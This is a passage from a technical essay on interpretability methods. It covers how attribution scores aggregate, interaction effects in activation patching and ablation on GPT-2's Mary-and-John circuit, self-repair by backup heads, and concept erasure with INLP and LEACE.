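Integrated gradients avoids this choice because it gives features 1 and 2 the same total whether they are scored separately or merged. On the straight line from the baseline to $(1,1,1)$, all three features equal $\alpha$, and the slope with respect to each is $\alpha^2$. Each feature therefore scores $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = ⅓$, and features 1 and 2 total ⅔. If one variable $t$ sets both, the function becomes $t^2x_3$, its slope with respect to $t$ is $2\alpha^2$ on the line, and the merged score is again ⅔. The totals match because merging leaves the straight path unchanged,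 whereas it changes Shapley values by removing orders of arrival.

### Signs, averages and top-k lists

Suppose a component raises the output by 3 at one token position and lowers it by 3 at another. Its signed total, or net contribution, is 0, while its absolute total, which counts changes in either direction, is 6. An analyst who searches for important components by signed total would miss this one.

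*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes this as a common problem, because automatic methods for finding circuits usually add up scores over positions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measured its size in 75 runs on five models by scoring the connections between components at each position. Adding the signed scores cancelled 7 to 13 percent of the absolute total. That loss is modest overall, but the scores for a few connections could still have cancelled completely.

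Absolute totals prevent cancellation but give up attribution completeness, because they need not equal the change in the output. They also depend on when the analyst takes absolute values. Taking them at each position and then adding gives 6, while adding first gives 0. The analyst cannot recover the 6 from the 0, because a component that does nothing would also give 0.

The type of average matters too. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) tracks features across several phrasings of the same fact. It discards any feature that moves in opposite directions on different prompts, then combines the scores $\Phi(p)$ from $m$ prompts with a power mean:

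$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_p \Phi(p)^\rho\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

Setting $\rho = ½$ favors features that recur across phrasings, while $\rho = 2$ favors features with a strong effect on even one. Suppose feature A scores 1 on each of four prompts, and feature B scores 3 on one prompt and 0 on the rest. With $\rho = ½$, A scores 1 overall and B about 0.19. With $\rho = 2$, A still scores 1 but B scores 1.5. The ranking therefore depends on whether the analyst wants a general mechanism or a strong one.

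Averaging percentages across prompts, like averaging averages in a database, can give a different result from calculating the percentage from the totals. Suppose ten heads supply 9 of the 10 units of change on one prompt and 1 of the 2 units on another. Their shares are 90 and 50 percent, which average to 70 percent, but they supplied 10 of the 12 units overall, or 83 percent. A report that these heads account for 70 percent of a behaviour should state which calculation it used. Recording the heads' contribution and the total change for each prompt allows either calculation.

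A top-k list keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring items, so lists for separate prompts can't be combined into a reliable overall list. Suppose heads A, B and C score 10, 9 and 0 on one prompt and 0, 9 and 10 on another. The top-1 lists contain A and C, which both average 5. B averages 9 but appears on neither list. The analyst has to average the full table before selecting the top heads. A top-k list also violates coverage, because the omitted heads are missing from the total. Adding a row for all other heads would restore coverage, as the residual group does for genes.

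Some summaries over inputs do have a meaningful total. Lelièvre and Chen start from complete scores $g_{i,j}$ for feature $j$ on input $i$ and weight them by how far the true answer $y_i$ lies from its mean $\mu_y$:

$$h_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}_i\bigl[g_{i,j}\,(y_i - \mu_y)\bigr]}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_y},$$

where $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the predictions and the true answers. By attribution completeness, the scores $h_j$ add up to the correlation between the two. Any group's total is a plain sum.

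Lelièvre and Chen used this method on a network that estimates the contrast of an image from a viewer's brain activity, with a correlation of 0.56. The first visual area, V1, had a large positive total, while V2 and V3 had negative ones. Lelièvre and Chen argue that V2 and V3 probably correct for overestimates that come from V1, so the network would not necessarily do better without them. The regions' totals add up to exactly 0.56, but a region's total does not predict how removing the region would affect the network.

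### Simpson's paradox

An average can also reverse a comparison that holds in every subgroup, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. In this invented example, an analyst scores two attention heads on easy and hard prompts, with 100 prompts for each head:

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on easy prompts | 0.2 (10 prompts) | 0.3 (90 prompts) |
| Average score on hard prompts | 0.8 (90 prompts) | 0.9 (10 prompts) |
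| Overall average | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Head B scores higher than head A on both easy and hard prompts, yet its overall average is less than half of A's. This is because both heads score higher on hard prompts, and the analyst tested A mostly on hard prompts and B mostly on easy ones. This imbalance could arise if the analyst keeps only the prompts on which each head is active.

Both overall averages are correct. Storing a sum and a count for each group avoids averaging averages, and it reproduces 0.74 and 0.36 exactly. Summarizability guarantees that each total matches the original data, but not that two totals are comparable. To compare the heads, the analyst has to score both on the same prompts or give the groups the same weights. With equal weights, B scores higher, 0.6 to 0.5.

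### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Training the same model again with a different random seed can change which feature ranks first, even if accuracy stays the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can fully escape this problem when training can favour either of two correlated features. In their setup, each model $f$ gives feature $j$ an importance $\varphi_j(f)$, such as its average absolute Shapley value over a dataset. They consider three properties of a ranking:

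- A faithful ranking places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- A decisive ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties. The paper's word for this is "complete", but the property is unrelated to attribution completeness.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which holds when, for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores $j$ higher and another that scores $k$ higher. A decisive ranking has to put one of them first, say $j$. If it is also stable, it puts $j$ first for every model. But one of the models scores $k$ higher, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

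The theorem follows largely from the assumption, so it matters only where the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it holds when correlated features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training method has no built-in bias toward any of them. Two retrained models should then disagree about half the time. The assumption fails if training always produces the same model.

Correlation between two features is not enough by itself to make their ranking unstable, although the paper's subtitle mentions no other condition. In the paper's simulations with a correlation of 0.7, the order flipped 53 percent of the time when both features had equal effects on the outcome, but never when their effects differed by 0.2. With the same difference in effects and a correlation of 0.9, the order flipped 48 percent of the time in one experiment and never in another. Still, Caraker and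 colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

Their remedy, called DASH, averages the importance scores over $M$ independently trained models:

$$\bar\varphi_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\varphi_j(f_i).$$

The variance of this average is proportional to $1/M$. Let $\Delta$ be the true average gap between two features, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the gap across models. Ranking the two features correctly 95 percent of the time takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models. That is 11 models if $\Delta/\sigma$ is 0.5, and about 120 if it is 0.15, as it was for two measurements of cell nuclei in a breast cancer dataset.

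For interchangeable features, $\Delta$ is zero and no number of models is enough to rank them reliably. Their averages tie exactly only if each feature dominates in equally many models, which is impossible with two features and 25 models. The averages will usually differ slightly, and which one is higher is still a matter of chance. The analyst therefore has to declare a tie when the gap is not statistically significant, as Caraker and colleagues recommend.

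In a test on artificial data, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent. Interchangeable features would have flipped about half the time in single models, so most of these pairs must have had a real gap. Another method left a pair unranked if the features' confidence intervals overlapped. Its flip rate was lower, at 0.2–3.1 percent, but it ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs.

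Averaging across models restores a stable order for features whose average importance differs, but it leaves interchangeable features tied and is no longer faithful to any single model. Suppose one lending model gives income a score of 8 and existing debt a score of 2, while a retrained version reverses them. Both features average 5. If the bank uses the first model, the tie poorly describes how that model makes decisions. Caraker and colleagues suggest telling rejected applicants that income and debt were jointly the main factors. This explanation would not change with the random seed, but it partly describes models that never assessed the applicant. For debugging a model in use, they recommend also reporting that model's own scores, with a warning that their order is unstable.

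Averaging attributions over models also requires each feature to mean the same thing in every model. This is true of a feature like income but generally not of attention heads. The fifth head in layer 3 may do different jobs in two separately trained models, so averaging its scores over both could combine unrelated components.

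## Do the effects of separate ablations add up?

Ablations are easy to chain because ablating an attention head, or a group of heads, leaves a model that can be ablated again. The order of the steps doesn't change the final model, but the measured effects often don't add up. Two ablations that each have no effect on a behaviour can together destroy it, and ablating every head in a model can do less damage than ablating a few.

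### Composing interventions

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, a theory of when a simple model faithfully summarises a complex one, treat a network as a set of variables. Each variable has a mechanism that computes its value from the others. A hard intervention replaces some of these mechanisms with constants, as zero and mean ablation do. Write $x \circ y$ for setting variable $X$ to $x$ and then variable $Y$ to $y$. Hard interventions obey two laws:

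$$x \circ y = y \circ x \quad \text{if } X \text{ and } Y \text{ are different variables},$$

$$x \circ y = y \quad \text{if } X \text{ and } Y \text{ are the same variable}.$$

Hard interventions on different variables can be applied in any order, and a later setting of the same variable overrides an earlier one. Any sequence of hard interventions therefore has a standard form, obtained by deleting every setting that a later one overrides and listing the rest in a fixed order. Two sequences are equivalent exactly when their standard forms match. Composing hard interventions always gives another hard intervention. Geiger and colleagues call any set of operations with this structure an intervention algebra.

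Replacing a mechanism with a new formula also satisfies both laws, but editing the existing mechanism may not. Flipping a yes-or-no variable twice restores the original model, so the second flip doesn't override the first. Likewise, halving a head's output twice leaves a quarter of it.

The laws also require the analyst to fix the replacement values before ablating anything. Suppose head 1 outputs 1 on average, and head 2 outputs head 1's output plus 1. Head 2's mean in the original model is 2, so mean ablation sets head 2 to 2. If the analyst zeroes head 1 first and then computes head 2's mean, the replacement value is 1, and the final model is different.

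Order matters for many learned interventions too. Activation steering changes a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, introduced LinEAS, which learns to multiply each activation by one number and add another. These maps are closed under composition, since applying two in a row gives another map of the same form, but the order can change the result. For example, doubling $z$ and then adding 1 gives $2z + 1$, while adding 1 first gives $2z + 2$.

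Rodríguez and colleagues trained separate maps for five concepts, such as "elephant" and "football", and applied them in pairs to Gemma2-2B. Both concepts appeared in 19 percent of the generated sentences with the best version of LinEAS, compared with 1.3 percent with an older method, Lin-AcT. But when applied alone, Lin-AcT's maps produced their concept 82 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the basic version of LinEAS. A map's success on its own is therefore a poor guide to its success in a chain.

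### Two components and one output

Suppose an output depends on two components, $a$ and $b$, which both equal 1, and ablating a component sets it to 0. The table shows how much the output falls for three simple functions.

| Output | Ablate $a$ | Ablate $b$ | Sum of the two | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $\max(a, b)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $a \cdot b$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

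The separate effects add up to the joint effect only in the first row. With the maximum, either component can produce the full output alone, so ablating one at a time shows no effect. With the product, the output needs both components, so adding the separate effects counts the same loss twice.

Deleting rows from a database has the same effects. If a table lists Dublin twice, deleting either row leaves the number of distinct names unchanged, but deleting both lowers it by one. A joined row behaves like the product. Deleting either of the two rows that produced it removes it, and deleting both has no further effect on it.

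The laws of the intervention algebra hold in all three cases because they concern the altered model, not how much each step contributed to the effect. If an analyst ablates $a$ and then $b$ in the second row, ablating $a$ has an effect of 0 and ablating $b$ has an effect of 1. Reversing the order swaps these values, though the final model is the same.

### Natural and pure indirect effects

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that this problem affects even the measurement of a single component by activation patching, the technique behind counterfactual ablation. Activation patching uses a clean prompt and a corrupted one. For the Mary-and-John task, the corrupted prompt keeps the sentence but replaces the names with three unrelated ones, so no name occurs twice.

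An analyst can patch in two directions. Noising runs the clean prompt and gives one component its corrupted value. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt and gives the component its clean value. Let $Y(a)$ and $Y(a')$ be the outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. Let $Y(a, M(a'))$ be the output on the clean prompt when component $M$ has its corrupted value, and let $Y(a', M(a))$ be the reverse. Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

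$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')),$$

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

The difference between them is the interaction (INT), so

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}.$$

(The names vary. In 2001 the computer scientist Judea Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure one.)

The NIE and PIE both measure what a component adds, the NIE with the rest of the model at its clean values and the PIE with the rest at its corrupted values. Suppose $a$ in the table above is the component and $b$ is everything else, and both fall from 1 to 0 on the corrupted prompt. For the sum, the NIE and PIE are both 1. For the maximum, the NIE is 0 and the PIE is 1, so the interaction is −1. For the product, the NIE is 1 and the PIE is 0, so the interaction is +1.

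A component's Shapley value, which the paper does not discuss, is the average of its NIE and PIE when the component and the rest of the model are treated as two players. That average is ½ for both the maximum and the product, so it doesn't show whether the component was redundant or indispensable.

### When the interaction is small

Interaction arises because the residual stream carries information around every component, and later layers combine this bypass with the component's own output. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in the bypass, and $\Psi$ the function that later layers compute from the residual stream $z$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

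$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_z \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|,$$

where the last factor is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$ in the region between the four runs. If $\Psi$ is flat there, effects simply add and the interaction is zero. It is also zero if the component or the bypass does not change.

An analyst can therefore reduce interaction by choosing similar prompts. In a subject-verb agreement task, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ in one word, ranking GPT-2 small's heads by NIE or by PIE gives almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.996 (1 means identical rankings). On the Mary-and-John task, the correlation is 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swaps the names and 0.509 when it uses three unrelated names. For GPT-2 medium, it falls to 0.15.

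Patching between similar prompts can also miss part of the mechanism. A sentence with the two names swapped still contains a repeated name, so patching barely affects the heads that detect repetition. One of these heads, L5H5 (layer 5, head 5), ranks second by NIE with unrelated names but falls outside the top 26 with swapped names.

The bound also explains why the problem rarely shows up in a common kind of benchmark, small transformers compiled with Tracr. Tracr turns a short program into the transformer's weights, so researchers know the correct circuit. It stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects mostly add. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component. A method that finds every circuit in these models may still fail on a trained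 model like GPT-2.

### The name movers and their backups

Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit by function. Nine heads detect that a name is repeated and where it occurs: three duplicate-token heads, two previous-token heads and four induction heads. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to steer attention away from the repeated name. Three name movers then copy the other name to the output. Two negative name movers push towards the wrong answer, and eight backup heads become more active when the name movers are missing.

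Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs. The table gives some of their results in units of logit difference, with each head's rank in brackets.

| Head | Job | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L9H0 | Backup | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
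| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |

L9H9 has by far the largest PIE, but the interaction cancels almost 90% of it. L9H6 ranks second by PIE, yet ablating it on the clean prompt improves the model's answer, so a search by NIE would reject it as harmful.

Ranking by PIE makes the opposite mistake. L5H5 helps locate the repeated name, but the name movers can use that information only with the help of several other heads. Restoring L5H5 alone on a corrupted prompt therefore has almost no effect. All nine heads that detect repetition rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 does by PIE.

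### From one component to many

Researchers usually score components one at a time and then ablate the best-scoring ones together. Let $Y(C)$ be the output on the clean prompt after patching every component in the set $C$, so that $Y(\emptyset)$ is the unaltered output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \text{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(T).$$

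The last sum contains a cross-interaction (xINT) for every pair, triple and larger group in $C$. A pair's xINT is the joint effect minus the sum of the two separate effects. It has the opposite sign to INT, so redundancy in the two-component table gives an INT of −1 and an xINT of +1. Testing every pair is not enough to predict the effect of a larger ablation. In $\max(a, b, c)$ with all three components at 1, ablating any one or two leaves the output unchanged, but ablating all three lowers it by 1.

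In another task in the paper, GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a later year than the first. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowers the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 expected from adding the separate effects. Each MLP partly compensates when the other is ablated, so their separate scores understate their joint importance.

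On the Mary-and-John task, ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Ablating all heads did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few odd prompts don't explain the result. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, because those heads then push the model towards the wrong name. Dividing the circuit's effect by the effect of all heads would therefore attribute 129 percent of the behaviour to the circuit.

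Cross-interactions also complicate the account of the backup heads. Wang and colleagues found that four of the eight behave like name movers. These four rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE, and all have a negative INT. Ablating the three name movers changes the effects of three of these four heads by less than 0.02, although it should increase the effect of any head that the name movers make redundant. Other backups change much more. L10H2 has an INT of only −0.07, but its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 switches from harming the task to helping it. A negative INT therefore shows that a head overlaps with something else in the model, but it doesn't identify what.

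### Self-repair

Researchers call it self-repair when later parts of a model compensate for an ablated component. McGrath and colleagues described an early case in 2023, which they named the Hydra effect. They found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused later layers to make up for the loss.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured self-repair on the Mary-and-John task in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups roughly tripled their direct contribution to the answer, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Ablating the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been offsetting part of the damage.

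Gong and colleagues prove that no score computed one component at a time on the intact model can reliably find such backups. For example, suppose the output is $\max(a, b)$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.9$. Ablating $b$ or changing it slightly has no effect, so its measurements are identical to those of a useless component with the same activation. The difference appears only after ablating $a$, when ablating $b$ lowers the output by 0.9.

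CoAx therefore measures each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after ablating a chosen set of heads, and ranks heads by how much the size of the effect grows. The change in the effect itself is exactly the sum of all interactions between the head and the chosen set, so they don't need to be calculated separately. With the name movers as the chosen set, CoAx ranked a documented backup above another head 94 percent of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 66.5 percent of the time. Ablating other groups of three heads that did similar damage did not expose the backups.

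Adding the top eight heads to the incomplete circuit also improved its completeness. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model, and found that the gap between their responses was 0.24 with the added heads, compared with 0.47 without them. The method is less precise elsewhere. Across twelve tests of four mechanisms, its scores correlated positively with measured repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

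Gong and colleagues define ablation as zeroing a head's contribution, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the contribution with values from prompts with other names. Their figures for the backups are therefore not directly comparable, and the choice of ablation may explain part of the difference.

### When more ablation reverses the error

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, studies ablations that edit a model's weights to remove a few directions from a component's output. The theory starts from an idealised model in which each component adds a term to a score whose sign decides the answer.

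Even in this additive model, patching and ablation can disagree about which components are important. In an example adapted from one of Khemais's constructions, the score on an input is −1, and three components each contribute −½ to it. On a second input that needs the opposite answer, each contributes +1. Patching one component with its value from the second input raises the score by 1.5, to +½, and flips the answer. Zeroing one component raises the score only to −½, which leaves the answer unchanged. Each component therefore looks decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation, even though zeroing all three does flip the answer. The effects add up exactly for the score but not for the decision, which matters whenever a paper reports accuracy.

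Khemais also derives when an ablation makes a model give both inputs the same answer. This "conditional collapse" is exact, with both scores midway between the originals, if the removed contributions cancel when summed over the two inputs and whatever remains is the same for both. Any two ablations that meet both conditions produce the same collapse, so adding components to the ablated set should not change which answer the model gives.

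In one trained network, ablating a second component restored an ability that the first ablation had destroyed. Khemais trained small transformers to look up a value by its key, with a marker that indicated whether the displayed key was literal or encoded. Ablating one head made one of these networks treat 93 percent of literal keys as encoded, while it still answered 96 percent of encoded ones correctly. When the MLP in the same layer was ablated along with the head, the network answered nearly all literal keys correctly but treated 98 percent of encoded keys as literal. Measurements showed that ablating both components badly violated the first condition.

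The idealised model also assumes that ablating a head leaves the MLP in the same layer unchanged, although the MLP reads the head's output. Khemais measured the resulting error for 39 ablations. The idealised model generally predicted the network's answers worse when this error was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. Khemais withdrew an error threshold that had seemed to clearly separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations, because nine of the full 39 violated it. These networks had only four layers and ten possible tokens. Khemais reports that a companion analysis tested the theory on a pretrained model, with mixed results.

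### The choice of ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices involved in any test of a circuit, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate a component's whole output or only its connections to particular later components. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination.

For the Mary-and-John circuit, the faithfulness score ranged from below 0 to above 100 percent depending on these choices, compared with 87 percent in the original test. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100 percent when the test also took the circuit's token positions into account. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because that version of the test best matches the original hypothesis. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, and so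 did taking replacement values from single prompts instead of an average.

The order of averaging also mattered. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then computed one percentage. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores, with a few prompts in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore be faithful on average but fail on many individual prompts.

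Even the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. One Tracr model reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. A connection from the input to one of its attention heads carries only each token's position, which the program needs. Replacing the connection's value with one from another prompt preserves this information, because positions are the same in every prompt, but replacing it with zero destroys it. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

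In earlier work, three automatic search methods failed to recover this circuit fully. That work searched by resampling but used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer. When Miller and colleagues used resampling both to search and to define the correct circuit, all three methods recovered it perfectly. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests the whole behaviour, including how the model determines that it should output a name. Mean ablation over similar prompts leaves that part intact and tests only the choice between names.

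Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) go further in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, stating that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. They credit this finding to Miller and colleagues, whose main case studies show changes in scores and in the correct circuit. In the Tracr example, a reversal could happen if one method includes the connection for positions and another leaves it out, because the first is right under zero ablation and the second under resampling. Seth and colleagues' software therefore reports several checks instead of a single faithfulness score.

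### What it costs to measure interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should measure interaction instead of trying to remove it. They point to epidemiology, where the interaction is often the finding. In one study of a stomach infection, alcohol appeared to raise the risk for younger people and lower it for older ones. In a language model, a large interaction is a sign that a component's effect depends on the prompt or on other components. Removing the interaction from the score would have hidden the heads that detect the repeated name.

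Getting the warning for single components takes little compute. For one prompt pair and GPT-2 small's 144 heads, an NIE ranking takes 146 runs of the model, one for each prompt and one for each head. Adding the PIE, which also gives the interaction, takes another 144. Testing every pair of heads takes 10,296 runs, and testing every subset of the 26-head circuit takes about 67 million. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that no exact method is feasible for large models.

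For a set already chosen, one extra run that ablates all its components together gives the total of their interactions. The analyst who ablated ten toxicity heads could compare the joint drop with the sum of the ten separate drops. A large gap would show that no head has a fixed share of the effect. A small gap is weaker evidence that the heads don't interact, because interactions can cancel. Suppose the output is $\max(a, b) + c \cdot d$ and all four components equal 1. Setting each to 0 separately gives drops that add up to 2, and setting all four to 0 together also gives a drop of 2, even though $a$ and $b$ are redundant and $c$ and $d$ depend on each other.

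Treating groups of heads as single components is a practical compromise, since the seven groups in the Mary-and-John circuit have only 128 possible combinations. But this requires knowing the groups in advance, and the interactions of single heads don't reveal them reliably. Induction heads and negative name movers both have a positive INT, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret these numbers because Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads by hand, partly by ablating whole groups together.

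## Does a probe or an erasure keep its meaning after the next step?

Analysts can remove concepts as well as components from a model. They train a probe for a concept such as gender, delete the direction the probe found from the activations, and either train another classifier on what remains or let the model continue running on the edited activations. The best methods guarantee that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited activations. That guarantee can fail after one more step, such as choosing among several labels, keeping only some of the inputs, or running the next layer.

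### Erasing what a probe finds

Deleting a probe's direction stops that probe from detecting the concept, but a newly trained probe may still detect it. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and others introduced in 2020, therefore trains a linear classifier, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and others proposed in 2021, uses INLP to test whether a language model relies on a concept. The analyst erases the concept, such as part of speech, from the model's activations and measures how much worse the model predicts words. As a control, the analyst removes the same number of random directions. Elazar and his co-authors found that a probe's accuracy on a concept did not predict how much erasing that concept worsened the model's word predictions.

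Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the rounds with a formula. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activation. "Beat" refers to the average loss, for any convex loss function, including the ones that usually train classifiers. For activations $X$ and concept labels $Z$, the formula is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

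Here $W$ rescales the activations so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $P$ projects onto the directions that vary with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Of all linear maps with a constant shift that achieve equal means, this one changes the activations least.

A small example, not from these papers, shows the difference. Let a concept $z$ and an unrelated property $n$ each be 1 or −1 at random, and let the activation be $(z+n,\ n)$. A probe recovers $z$ perfectly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. After INLP removes that direction, only the sum $z + 2n$ is left, and a new linear classifier can still predict $z$ with 75 percent accuracy. A second round removes the sum too and leaves $(0, 0)$. LEACE, applied to the original activation, returns $(n, n)$, which erases $z$ and keeps $n$.

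### Usable information and guardedness

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, asked what a further classifier can reveal after erasure. They measure the information about a concept that a limited family of classifiers $\mathcal{V}$ can use:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Z) = H_{\mathcal V}(Z) - H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid X).$$

The first term is the lowest average loss the family can reach without using the representation $X$, and the second is the lowest it can reach using $X$. For a concept with two equally common values, the difference is between 0 and 1 bit. A representation is guarded to within $\varepsilon$ if this difference is less than $\varepsilon$. Ravfogel and colleagues focus on log-linear models, which include logistic regression and its multiclass version.

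If the family contained every possible classifier, usable information would equal ordinary mutual information, and the data-processing inequality would apply. It states that no calculation on $X$ can add information about $Z$: for any label $\hat{Y}$ computed from $X$ alone,

$$I(\hat{Y}; Z) \le I(X; Z).$$

A further calculation cannot increase mutual information, which already counts everything that any calculation could extract. But it can increase what a limited family of probes can extract, because it may perform steps that those probes cannot. For example, decrypting a file adds no information to it but makes it readable.

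### Two labels and four quadrants

The first theorem covers a binary concept and a binary downstream classifier. It uses a simplified family of models, each of which assigns a fixed probability $\delta$ on one side of a linear boundary and $1-\delta$ on the other. If the representation is guarded to within $\varepsilon$ against this family, so is the label of any binary linear classifier applied to it. This holds because a model that uses only the label can give only one answer for each side of the classifier's boundary, and the family already contains a model that gives the same answers directly from the representation.

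A related result uses accuracy instead of information. Suppose both values of the concept are equally common and no linear classifier predicts the concept more than $\varepsilon$ better than chance. Then the rates at which a binary classifier assigns each label differ between the two concept groups by at most $4\varepsilon$, summed over both labels. This holds even if the concept is unevenly distributed within each label.

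With more than two labels, the guarantee can break completely. Suppose there are four equally common clusters at $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the concept is whether the two coordinates have the same sign. No line separates the two groups. Both groups have mean $(0,0)$, so Belrose and colleagues' condition holds exactly and the best logistic regression always predicts a probability of 50 percent.

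A linear classifier trained to predict the quadrant can score the four labels by taking the point's dot product with $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$, then pick the label with the highest score. At the point $(1,1)$ the scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so it picks the first label. Labels 1 and 3 mean the signs agree, and labels 2 and 4 mean they differ. A second linear classifier given only the label can therefore recover the concept perfectly, so the usable information has risen from 0 to 1 bit.

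The four scores are linear functions of the representation, so they give a linear classifier no new information. Picking the highest score is the nonlinear step. A language model's output scores are also used to choose one token from tens of thousands, so the linearity of the output layer may not keep an erased concept from being recovered, as earlier work had assumed it would.

The general theorem applies when $K$ linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept. Some $K$-class model then has labels that carry almost the full bit of information about the concept, however well the representation is guarded against log-linear models. The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

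The quadrants also show how much the binary theorem depends on its simplified family, which the paper does not point out. A binary classifier that tests whether $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ selects only the cluster at $(1,1)$. The signs agree at every point in that cluster but at only a third of the other points, so the classifier's label carries 0.31 bits of information about a concept that LEACE would treat as already erased. The theorem still holds because the same boundary predicts the concept correctly for three of the four clusters, so the data are not guarded against the simplified family.

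Perfect guardedness against that family is a strong condition. If two equally common groups have the same share of points on each side of every linear boundary, the Cramér–Wold theorem implies that their distributions are identical, so no classifier could tell them apart. LEACE guarantees only equal means, so it does not ensure guardedness against that family, even for binary labels.

### Gender in short biographies

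Ravfogel and colleagues tested both cases on a dataset of short biographies labeled with gender and profession. They erased gender from each biography's final representation in BERT, an older language model, using RLACE, which trains a linear classifier to predict a concept and a projection to prevent that prediction. Afterwards, linear classifiers predicted gender at most 2 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common gender.

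For each of 15 random pairs of professions, a classifier was trained on RLACE-treated representations to tell the two apart. Its labels revealed much less about gender than the original representations did. Binary classifiers built to leak gender revealed more, which shows that RLACE's protection was imperfect on new data, but they still revealed less than the original representations.

They then gave the leaking classifier 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 labels. With 4 to 8 labels, it recovered almost all the gender information. The classifier was trained to make its labels reveal gender, so they did not stand for professions. The result is strong evidence that the information survives erasure, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary classifier of many professions would leak.

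### Selecting inputs after erasure

Groups with equal means over a whole dataset can have different means within part of it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies hospitals that share image embeddings, the vectors a vision model computes from X-rays, so that others can detect a collapsed lung. A chest tube in the image reveals earlier treatment, which the hospital may want to hide.

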